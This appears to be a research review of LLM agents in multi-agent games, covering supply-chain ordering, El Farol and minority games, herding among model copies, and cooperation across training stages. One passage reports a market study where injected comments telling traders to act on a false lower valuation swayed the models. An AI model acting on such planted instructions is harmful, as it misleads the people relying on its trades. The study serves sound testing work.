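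The models' results also varied widely, with the standard deviation of the order variance larger than its mean in all four single-model teams. Random customer demand may account for part of this spread. When agents could see the stock and backlog of every firm, the mean order variance fell in all four teams, and the standard deviation for GPT-5 fell from 46 to 9.

The strength of the bullwhip effect also depends on how the prompt describes an agent's attitude to risk. In a 24-period game, *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found the effect strongest when agents were risk-averse and gave priority to avoiding shortages, and weakest when they were risk-neutral and balanced the costs of stock and backlog.

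### How much of the pipeline the agents count

Researchers test whether agents neglect stock in transit by estimating how much an extra case in transit reduces the next order, compared with an extra case in the warehouse. An agent that fully counts stock in transit reacts equally to both. Jiang and colleagues found a weaker reaction to cases in transit in every setup, including those where agents could see the stock of every firm. They report that the difference is statistically significant but don't give its size.

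Joo and colleagues measured how much weight newer models give to goods on the way, compared with goods in stock, when they place orders. In their supply chain, an importer replaces the distributor and receives its goods through a port that a typhoon may close. The GPT-6.2 Sol retailer, for example, cut its order by 0.25 cases for each extra case in stock and by 0.20 for each extra case on the way, so it gave goods on the way 80% of the weight it gave stock.

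| Decision-maker | Share of pipeline stock counted |
|---|---|
| People in Sterman's experiment | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69% to 90%, depending on the firm |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% to 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler |

Sonnet ordered more at the retailer and the factory when more stock was already on its way. The other three models took account of a larger share of this incoming stock than Sterman's players did, but none took account of all of it. The prompts stated the incoming stock and the distribution of demand, which probably made the task easier than in Long and colleagues' game, where demand doubles without notice.

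In normal weather, orders from all four models varied less than customer demand at every firm, so there was no classical bullwhip. Zhao and colleagues had found one in all five of the older models they tested in 2025. But newer models do not always order smoothly, since the very large swings in Amar's games came from late-2026 models. The Opus and Sonnet chains ordered smoothly but still cost 44% and 77% more than a chain that restored a fixed stock target, mainly because they held more stock.

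A warning that the port might close raised Sonnet's mean cost by 169 and Opus's by 62, compared with 26 for Sol and 17 for Terra. The increases for Sol and Terra could be due to chance. When a second warning raised the probability of closure to 70% and the port did close, Sonnet's wholesaler kept ordering more from the importer, which could not get new supplies, and the importer's cumulative backlog over the run tripled. Sonnet counted the smallest share of its pipeline and had the largest cost increase from the warning, but four models are too few to establish a general link between the two.

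Joo and colleagues ran the models on ten demand sequences and sampled each decision once, so the variation in their results combines differences in demand with randomness in the models' answers. Running each sequence many times would show whether models that count more of their pipeline also behave more consistently across runs.

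## When many copies of one model choose at once

In a supply chain, a bad order passes from one firm to the next, but when many agents want the same limited resource at once, the result can be bad even if no single decision is. Each agent may have a good reason for its choice, but if they all reason alike, they all make the same choice at once, which is called herding. Herding is most harmful in games where an option benefits agents only if few choose it.

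### The El Farol and minority games

The El Farol Bar game is based on a problem the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in 1994. Players decide whether to go to a bar, and going is worthwhile only if attendance stays within a limit. They know only how many people came in past weeks. Moro explains in *The Minority Game* why no forecast can be right if everyone acts on it. For example, if everyone expects a full bar, nobody goes, and the forecast is wrong.

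Arthur gave each simulated person several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and had them follow whichever rule had predicted best so far. Attendance then fluctuated around the limit. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), the variety of rules is what keeps attendance from settling into wasteful regular cycles.

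The minority game, in which the less popular of two sides wins, is a more exact version. An odd number of players, N, each choose +1 or −1, and the net vote A is the sum of their choices. With 11 players, a 6–5 split gives five winners, the most possible, and an 11–0 split gives none. Drivers who choose between two roads face a similar problem.

### How a small correlation adds up

The variance of the net vote over rounds measures how far the split strays from even. Suppose every player picks each side half the time, so that each choice has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If every pair has correlation c,

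Var(A) = N + N(N − 1)c = N[1 + (N − 1)c].

Independent coin flips have c = 0 and a variance of N. With N = 11 and c = 0.2, the variance is 11 × 3 = 33, three times as high as for coin flips. With 101 players and the same correlation, it is 21 times as high. The variance is lower than for coin flips only when the correlation is negative. With 11 players, a 6–5 split in every round has a variance of 1, which requires c = −1/11.

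Copies of one model make correlated choices when their probability of picking a side depends on information they all read. If each copy picks side A with probability 0.5 whatever has happened, and the software samples each choice separately, the correlation c is zero. Suppose instead that each copy picks A with probability 0.7 after half of all histories and 0.3 after the other half. Each copy still picks A half the time overall, but if A counts as +1 and the other side as −1, its average choice is +0.4 or −0.4 depending on the history, so c = 0.4² = 0.16. For 11 copies, the variance is then 2.6 times that of coin flips.

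Learning from experience can reduce crowding or make it worse. In the standard minority game, players remember which side won the last m rounds. Each has a few fixed strategies and uses the one that would have won most often so far. Moro shows that the outcome depends on 2^m/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. When this ratio is small, far more than half the players lose. When it is near 0.5, players do better than if they chose by flipping coins, and when it is large, they do about as well as if they flipped coins.

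### Copies asked to give different answers

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether copies of a model can differ when they have no history. They gave 16 models 12 open requests, such as naming any city, and repeated each request 50 times per condition. In one condition the model only had to answer. In the other two, the prompt promised a reward for matching another language model's answer or for giving a different one. The researchers also gave the requests to 301 people. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

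| Pair | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models did respond to the incentive, and their written reasoning in the last condition was mostly about choosing something obscure. But two copies that both look for an obscure city can still pick the same one. The results also varied widely between models. When copies were rewarded for differing, those of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time and those of DeepSeek-R1 only 11%.

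Explicit randomization helped copies make different choices. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. Raising the temperature also lowered agreement, but it did so even in the matching condition, where the goal was to agree. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself lowered agreement by only 2 percentage points.

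In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves in one-round games without communication. On their scale, 0 is equilibrium play, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst. In a game that rewards players for choosing different actions from each other, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, so a capable model may have used these roles to choose different actions.

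Giving copies of a model different roles is not always enough for them to coordinate. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), two copies that had to choose different targets never completed the task at temperature 0, even when the prompt made one the leader and the other the follower. Coordination is even harder in larger groups. When Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six agents in a two-action congestion game, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below equilibrium. They left the two stronger models out of the team games to save money.

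### Overload with three or four agents

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (February 2026), Mori and Johnson reported on 43 runs of a small El Farol game, each lasting 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request one unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it scored −1.

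With four agents and a capacity of two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for the larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and in 53.8% for the smaller ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku).

Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents that request at random with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so that expected demand equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, each requests with probability 1/3. The probability that nobody requests is 8/27 and that exactly one agent does is 12/27, so the overload rate is 7/27, or 25.9%. With four agents and two units, each requests with probability 1/2. Exactly three agents request with probability 4/16 and all four with probability 1/16, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%.

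Both groups of models overloaded the resource much more often than this, but so would self-interested agents playing an equilibrium. In the four-agent game, an agent that requests wins if at most one other agent does, and an agent that holds back wins only if all three others request. The two choices have equal chances of winning when each agent requests with a probability of about 0.65, and overload then occurs in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to equilibrium play, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

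The 72.5% overload rate is also weak evidence of herding, because four agents that each independently requested 74% of the time would produce the same rate. The larger models requested too often. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so average demand must have been at least 2.2 units, above the capacity of two.

How often agents request depends heavily on the prompt. In games with three larger models and one unit, the overload rate was 25% when the prompt described all the agents as cautious, 70% when it described them as contrarian, 81% when it told them that patterns repeat, and 89% when it described them as optimistic. By the researchers' measure, the agents' choices in these runs were almost uncorrelated.

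Besides model size, the runs also differed in the number of agents, the capacity, the personalities in the prompts and the source of randomness. In some runs, for example, the software reversed each final decision with probability 0.15. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may have affected the comparison and give no confidence intervals for it.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. They grouped all agents by behavior and placed 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent games with larger models in a cluster of 42. On average, its members requested during an overload in only 20.6% of rounds. At an overload rate of 72.5%, the 19 agents alone would bring that average above 23%, even if the other 23 never requested during an overload. Either the two figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

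### Model diversity, individual learning and groups

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, followed in March with seven agents built on six very small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. They have 124 to 410 million parameters, and none of them reads a description of the game. Each model receives a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. Software outside the model adds up the probabilities of all numbers within capacity. The total, x, is the model's forecast of the chance that demand will fit. The agent then requests a unit with probability

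p·x + (1 − p)(1 − x),

where p sets how far it follows the forecast. If x is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 requests with probability 0.8, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and requests with probability 0.2.

The paper's "reinforcement learning" changes only p, by small random steps. Unlike GRPO, it never updates the language models' weights. In some runs, another program also grouped agents with similar values of p, and agents could leave a group if their loyalty fell.

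The effects of model diversity and learning depended on how scarce capacity was. When capacity (C) was below about half the number of agents (N), overload was lowest for independent agents that requested with probability C/N and highest for identical models with learning. Different models without learning fell in between. When capacity was above half the number of agents, different models with learning brought overload close to zero.

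In games with 15 agents, groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the number of agents, and raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%. The seven agents typically formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own. This limited how many agents could move together, which helped when capacity was scarce. When capacity was plentiful, demand varied more than it would have without groups.

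Johnson concludes that diversity and learning increase overload when resources are scarce. The comparison behind this is weak because the baseline of "identical models" without learning used no language model, only coin flips with a probability that already accounts for capacity. Among the populations that learned, those with different models overloaded a scarce resource less often than those with identical models.

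The turning point at one half may also come from the design. The starting values of p were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so if the models make similar forecasts, the average probability of requesting starts at exactly one half, whatever the forecast is. Expected demand therefore starts at 3.5 units, which exceeds a capacity of three but not four.

Individual agents can do well while the system fails. In the setup with seven agents, one unit of capacity, and both groups and learning, demand exceeded capacity in 91.5% of rounds, but the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. They could win by expecting an overload and holding back.

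### When the stronger model becomes the crowd

A better model may be less useful when many competitors use it too. Chong, Khor and Ismady studied this in *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) by mixing a stronger and a weaker model in a minority game.

Suppose that a share f of the players use the stronger model. After a given history, the weaker players lean towards one side and choose it with probability ½ + e, so e measures how predictable they are. The stronger players choose the opposite side with probability q, which measures their reliability. Per player, the weaker group adds 2e(1 − f) to the net vote for its preferred side, and the stronger group subtracts (2q − 1)f. The two pulls balance when

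2e(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, or f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1).

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold f* is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Below it, the side the weaker players prefer is the majority, so choosing the other side is better. Above it, there are enough stronger players to make their own side the majority.

If the stronger players herd, all continuing to use the same rule, their advantage in a very large population falls from 0.8 to −0.8 points per round at the threshold. If they instead divide so that their favored side stays just below half, they keep an advantage of 2e/f, which is 0.4 when their share is one half. Beyond the threshold, a more reliable model doesn't increase their advantage even if they divide perfectly, because the weaker players' mistakes limit how much they can win.

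The pilot experiment had 11 agents that saw the winning side in each of the last three rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the weaker. Each run had 100 rounds, and the researchers discarded the first 50. The table compares Pro's advantage, in points per round, with what herding and sharing would produce in a group of this size.

| Pro agents | Share | Runs | Measured advantage | Herding | Sharing |
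|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 3 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 3 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results are much closer to herding than to sharing. By the time Pro agents made up 55% of the group, their advantage had reversed. In the mixed groups, Pro agents' choices correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.25, while Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 agents ran Pro, the correlation was 0.16 and the variance of the net vote was 2.59 times that of coin flips, as the formula predicts. Each Pro agent in that group lost 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 per agent in a group of 11 Flash-Lite agents and about 0.25 in a group of 11 coin flippers.

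In the pilot, the advantage of a single Pro agent has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be zero. The evidence for the reversal comes from only two runs, with advantages of −0.25 and −0.41. Chong and colleagues use their estimates of e (0.039) and q (0.737) to predict a threshold of 0.14. This is close to the measured 0.13, but the prediction's 95% range is 0.07 to 0.25. They tested no share between 0.27 and 0.55, so the reversal could begin anywhere in that gap.

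The reversal also doesn't show that Pro was taking the weaker agents into account. Six agents out of 11 are the majority if they act together, whichever side they choose. A shared rule that ignored the weaker agents would give an advantage of −0.28, almost the same as the −0.30 for herding against them. Pro chose against the weaker agents' lean in 54% of cases, compared with the 60% expected from herding and the 50% expected from a rule that ignored them.

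### Why private random numbers did not help

If the problem is that the stronger agents act alike, randomness should make their choices less correlated. Chong and colleagues repeated the pilot but added to each agent's prompt a private random number between 0 and 1, which the agent could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.25 to 0.09 with six agents and from 0.24 to 0.01 with two, but it hardly changed with three.

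The lower correlation did not restore the advantage. With six Pro agents, the advantage was still −0.24, in a single run. With one Pro agent, it went from +0.11 to −0.04, but these figures are too noisy to establish a real loss.

The theory explains why a little randomness is not enough. If each stronger agent replaces its choice with a coin flip at rate r, the group stays below the majority only when r exceeds

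1 − 2e(1 − f) / [(2q − 1)f].

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the required rate is 22% at a share of 0.3, 67% at 0.5 and 96% at 0.9. With the pilot's estimates and six Pro agents, the required rate is about 86%. Pro's choices matched the rule "A if the number is below one half" in 58% of calls. An agent that followed the number about a sixth of the time would match the rule equally often.

The agents also could not know the right rate, because it depends on how many others run the same model, and their prompts did not include that number. A single stronger agent should not randomize at all, because it has no copies whose choices it needs to differ from.

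Even the right rate would have gained Pro agents little. The Flash-Lite agents were so hard to predict that, in a large population with the same estimates, a Pro agent could earn at most about 0.07 points per round at this share. The Flash-Lite agents also received random numbers, which changed their play, so the test does not isolate the effect on Pro.

### A bar that fills gradually

Copies of one model do not always swing between all going and all staying away. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a spatial version of the bar game in which 20 copies of GPT-4o started at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents moved one square at a time, kept written memories and sent messages to nearby agents. Those in the bar learned whether it was comfortable, meaning that fewer than 12 agents were inside.

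In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above the limit. Agents inside the bar chose to stay 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. Those who had been inside longest were the least likely to leave.

This is steadier than the El Farol game that Huang and colleagues ran with ten copies of GPT-3.5, where choices fluctuated more than in easier games. The difference in models may matter, but so does the design. Agents with different positions, memories and messages read different prompts and arrive at different times. In the minority game, all agents choose at once after seeing the same list of winning sides and their own records. Takata and colleagues also gave their agents no goal, so staying in a crowded bar was not necessarily a mistake.

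### Markets where agreement can help

Acting alike can be useful in a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The traders saw an estimate of this value, and the price moved with the balance of their orders. As Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite replaced more of the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely.

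Then the researchers added eight comments to every prompt in every round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow bad instructions. Each condition had three runs.

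In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios. After removing the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, they found that what remained was more similar between more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. But each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Some of the remaining similarity may also be a sensible response to the same news.

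*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes other market experiments, at the Federal Reserve, in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. Agents with different information have less reason to act alike, even if they run the same model.

### When diversity helps and when it harms

Mixing models helps most when only a few agents can win and the models have different habits. If 12 agents run the same model and each pair's choices have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their net vote is 3.2 times what it would be if they flipped coins. If six of them instead run a second model whose choices are unrelated to the first's, this ratio falls to 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. If the two models tend to choose opposite sides, with a correlation of −0.2 between them, it falls to 0.8, which is better than coin flips.

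Using models from different developers may not be enough to get this benefit if capable models from different companies respond to news in similar ways. The drop in agreement from 27% to 8% in the table of open questions comes mainly from comparing copies of one model with different models. The market study instead compared different models from one developer with different models from several, so the two results are compatible. Using different models also offers little protection when they all read the same false report.

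Diversity is a disadvantage when agents need to match. On the same set of questions, when matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with an average of 52% across all pairs of models.

Diversity also cannot correct demand that is too high on average; the agents need to request less often. If three agents share one unit and each requests it 90% of the time, independent choices overload it in 97% of rounds. If all three always make the same choice, they overload it in only 90% of rounds, although every overload then involves all three agents.

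An operator who knows the number of agents, N, and the capacity, C, can have each agent request with probability C/N. This matches average demand to capacity and avoids correlated choices without needing different models. Self-interested agents would request more often than this, so the operator would have to enforce the rule. In the four-agent game, if the other three agents request half the time, an agent wins with probability 1/2 if it requests and 1/8 if it holds back.

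## Instruction tuning, reasoning training and supervised fine-tuning

Developers had post-trained almost every model in these experiments before releasing it. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests and give answers people prefer, while reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem at length before answering. Either could change how a model responds to a partner that exploits it, and therefore how a long game turns out.

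### Cooperating with an exploitative partner

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared two instruction-tuned models with three reasoning models in a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each model played 50 runs against each of four scripted opponents, two generous and two extortionate. The harsher extortionate opponent never cooperates after the model defects, and cooperates 54% to 69% of the time after the model cooperates.

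The table shows the model's cooperation rate with generous opponents minus its rate with extortionate ones. It also shows the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after it cooperated and the opponent defected.

| Model | Type | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
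| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models passively comply when exploited, while reasoning models give up long-term cooperation for immediate gain. Llama and Qwen fit this description, but the two groups overlap, since Gemma reacts slightly more to its opponents than Olmo on both measures.

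Continuing to cooperate can also be reasonable, even though it benefits the extortionist more. Against the harsher extortionist, a model that always cooperates scores about 55 points on average over 30 rounds and the extortionist scores about 113, while a model that always defects scores exactly 30. Retaliation could help against an opponent that learns from it, but these opponents follow fixed rules.

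The evidence for short-term thinking comes from Qwen's written reasoning. It gives the opponent a probability p of cooperating, so that cooperating earns 3p and defecting always earns more, 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. This calculation wrongly treats p as fixed, when the opponent's next move depends on Qwen's current one. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, Qwen's score on the first measure rose from +0.53 to +0.80, while Llama's hardly changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. The paper's group averages show a larger rise for reasoning models, from +0.29 to +0.80, because they compare Qwen alone with the reminder to all three reasoning models without it.

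A test with groups of five copies of a model fits the distinction better. When the prompt told two of the five to keep cooperating and forgive defections, the other three cooperated more in Qwen (by 14 percentage points) and DeepSeek (by 12), about the same in Olmo, and less in Gemma (by 9) and Llama (by about 12). But in one-round games with no information about the partner, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned ones only 20%, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. That comparison used only ten trials.

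SODE measures average cooperation and how cooperation depends on the previous round, but it does not report how much the 50 runs against each opponent differed.

Compliance can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. After the other player had defected, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time with instructions written for human participants, but 2% of the time with a reworded version. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in either role.

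### Strategies that newer models write

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) provides an indirect check on four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and turned them into code, rather than choosing an action each round. It wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three prompt styles, and the strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds.

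A simulation of evolution used the resulting scores, starting with 12 agents, four of each attitude. At each step, one agent was copied and the copy replaced another agent. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and the process ran until all 12 had the same attitude. If scores made no difference, each attitude would win a third of the time. Over 500 simulations for each model and prompt style, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the 12 combinations and the neutral one in the other two. Aggressive strategies won 2% to 27% of the time. When eight of the 12 agents started as aggressive and the software reversed 10% of all actions, aggressive strategies won 52% to 77% of the time, close to the 67% expected by chance.

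The neutral strategies are the most relevant to SODE because the prompt did not ask for a particular attitude. With the default prompt, they cooperated with each other 88% to 100% of the time, but with aggressive strategies only 2% to 63% of the time. So these models mostly wrote strategies that sustain cooperation and withdraw it from an exploiter. This does not show that the models would play the same way if they chose each move round by round, and the study does not separate instruction-tuned from reasoning models. The percentages describe variation between simulated populations, since the models made no choices after writing the code.

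### Comparing one model before and after training

The finished models in SODE differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of one training stage, as do the four small models in the message experiments. The DeepSeek model learned to reason by imitating a larger model's answers, so "reasoning training" covers more than one method. The prompts also allowed reasoning models to think for up to 60 lines but required instruction-tuned models to explain themselves in under 100 words. Any of these differences could have affected cooperation.

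A better test compares the same model before and after each training stage. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) did this for two Qwen models that bargained with GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Supervised fine-tuning raised the models' share of the gains from trade by 15 to 40 percentage points, and reinforcement learning then returned it to about its starting level. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown almost no change. These results are averages and don't measure variance.

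In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to repeated games. They tested three versions of each of seven families of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, trained only to predict text; the version after supervised fine-tuning; and a later version after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

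Across six two-action games, seeing the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 in the final versions. Most of the increase in this effect therefore appeared with supervised fine-tuning. The difference between 1.2 and 8.1 is barely statistically significant, and InternLM2 changed in the opposite direction.

Liu and colleagues also report the standard deviation over five runs, so their results are the most direct evidence on how training stages affect run-to-run variance. The table shows the percentage of choices that were to contribute in a public goods game with 40 visible rounds, at the setting where contributing cost the least.

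| Model family | Last stage | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | DPO | 20.3 ± 23.7 | 8.5 ± 2.1 | 16.1 ± 6.1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | DPO | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 40.7 ± 7.0 | 34.1 ± 4.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 98.5 ± 0.1 | 50.6 ± 2.6 | 45.4 ± 6.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 56.8 ± 1.5 | 90.6 ± 2.9 |
| InternLM2 7B | RLHF | 36.9 ± 2.1 | 46.4 ± 2.9 | 54.4 ± 0.9 |
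| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | RLHF | 16.8 ± 19.6 | 63.9 ± 14.2 | 50.7 ± 9.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 98.6 ± 0.2 | 35.6 ± 6.6 | 3.8 ± 0.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning made runs much more alike for OLMo but less alike for SmolLM2, Tülu and DeepSeekMath. The base versions of those three contributed almost every time, so their runs could vary little. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative action at least 99.6% of the time at every payoff level in three games, so it was probably repeating a favored answer rather than weighing the payoffs. Each run's figure is an average over 200 rounds, so the table doesn't show how often agents switched actions.

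### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these preferences and supplies the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response and π₀ is the probability before training, DPO increases the difference

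log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)].

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) extends this to multi-turn tasks by treating a more successful attempt as the better response and a less successful one as the worse. The formula rewards only the gap between their probabilities, so both probabilities can fall as long as that of the worse response falls further. The formula therefore does not directly determine how predictable the model becomes.

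DPO increased the spread between runs in three of the four families above and reduced it in the other. None of these changes is clear evidence of an effect, because with five runs per version, chance alone could easily produce a threefold difference in standard deviation. The direction also depends on the payoffs. At the next payoff level, where contributing cost more, Tülu's standard deviation fell from 4.8 to 2.4 after DPO instead of rising. DPO made the drop in cooperation caused by a longer history larger in SmolLM2, Tülu and Zephyr but smaller in OLMo.

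The developers of these models used DPO to improve their general responses rather than their play in games. No published experiment appears to have measured a model's run-to-run variance before and after preference tuning on repeated games, so it is unknown whether such tuning would make play more stable.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite work showing that RLHF makes a model's outputs less diverse. In their own tests, base models predicted people's choices in multi-round games better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons, although the post-trained versions did better in the first round. This suggests that post-training changes how models interpret the history of a game. The evidence is indirect because the tests measured how well models predict human choices, not how the models themselves play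 or how much their play varies.

### Learning from an ideal player's choices

Researchers can also fine-tune a model directly on examples of strategic choices. They can generate these examples from a utility function by specifying what the player values and what it expects its opponent to do, then calculating the best action for many different payoffs. They can also solve the game and use the equilibrium action as the answer.

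Lu and colleagues used the first method to train two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each. The "rational" version's examples show choices that maximize the player's own expected points. The "moral" version's examples show choices that give equal weight to those points and to what the player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy. All the examples come from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. The opponent's assumed cooperation rates are those of human participants: 33% when moving first, 28% in response to cooperation and 11% in response to defection.

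In one example, players earn 81 points each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 90 and the cooperator 34. A first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting. The rational player therefore cooperates when moving first, but always defects when moving second, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. Under the moral calculation, the second mover should instead answer cooperation with cooperation, because both players then earn 81. The training text includes these steps as well as the final answer.

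If every training example of a situation has the same answer, a model that imitates the examples perfectly gives that answer a probability of one. Its choices become very consistent, but the examples don't show what to do when the opponent is different. In Lu and colleagues' results, for example, the rational version always cooperated as first mover and always defected as second mover, across 50 trials at each of six payoff settings. However, its stated beliefs about the opponent were far more optimistic than those in its training examples.

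When the payoffs were 80 for defecting alone, 65 for mutual cooperation, 25 for mutual defection and 20 for cooperating alone, cooperating first was the better choice under the training beliefs, by 32.6 points to 31.1. The model cooperated, although defecting was better under its own stated beliefs, by 50.3 to 41.6. At another setting, it cooperated every time even though defecting was better under both sets of beliefs. Lu and colleagues suggest that it was trained on too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

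The training did not make the model reliably rational in other games either. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting always earned the responder 10 points, less than any offer. The rational version accepted every offer of 40 points, 24% of offers of 25, and no offers of 15. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had accepted every offer of 25 and 54% of offers of 15.

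Supervised fine-tuning may also teach a model to sound strategic before it learns how to reason strategically. In *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025), a model trained on economic problems with supervised fine-tuning went through the payoffs informally. After further training with GRPO, it mapped out the whole game and worked backward from the end. This comparison uses written answers to one game.

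Lu and colleagues tested longer play in a market where two firms set prices for 300 rounds. They did three runs for each pair of agents and each prompt. One prompt emphasized long-run profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The equilibrium price in a single round is 1.473, and two firms acting as a monopoly would charge 1.925. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

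| Pair of agents | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Rational | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral | 1.639 | 1.436 |

With the undercutting prompt, the rational pair's prices averaged almost exactly the equilibrium price but were widely spread around it, so the average does not show that play converged on the equilibrium. Moral agents tended to settle on a price, so their prices varied less within a run. Lu and colleagues plot these differences but do not report variances, and three runs are too few to measure run-to-run variance well.

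### Training toward equilibrium, and Matching Pennies

Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, trained Gemma 3 12B to play equilibria in five classic games. Beyond supervised fine-tuning, their method rewards correct answers to questions about the game, including what to do if the other player chooses a given action, and adds scores from language models that judge the play. It also uses preference training to favor equilibrium play over other combinations of actions. Because they used all these methods together, the results do not show what any one contributed.

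After training, the players chose equilibrium actions much more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection, so more successful training lowered both players' earnings. In Chicken, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, the trained players reached an equilibrium reliably only after another trained model added short rules to their prompts.

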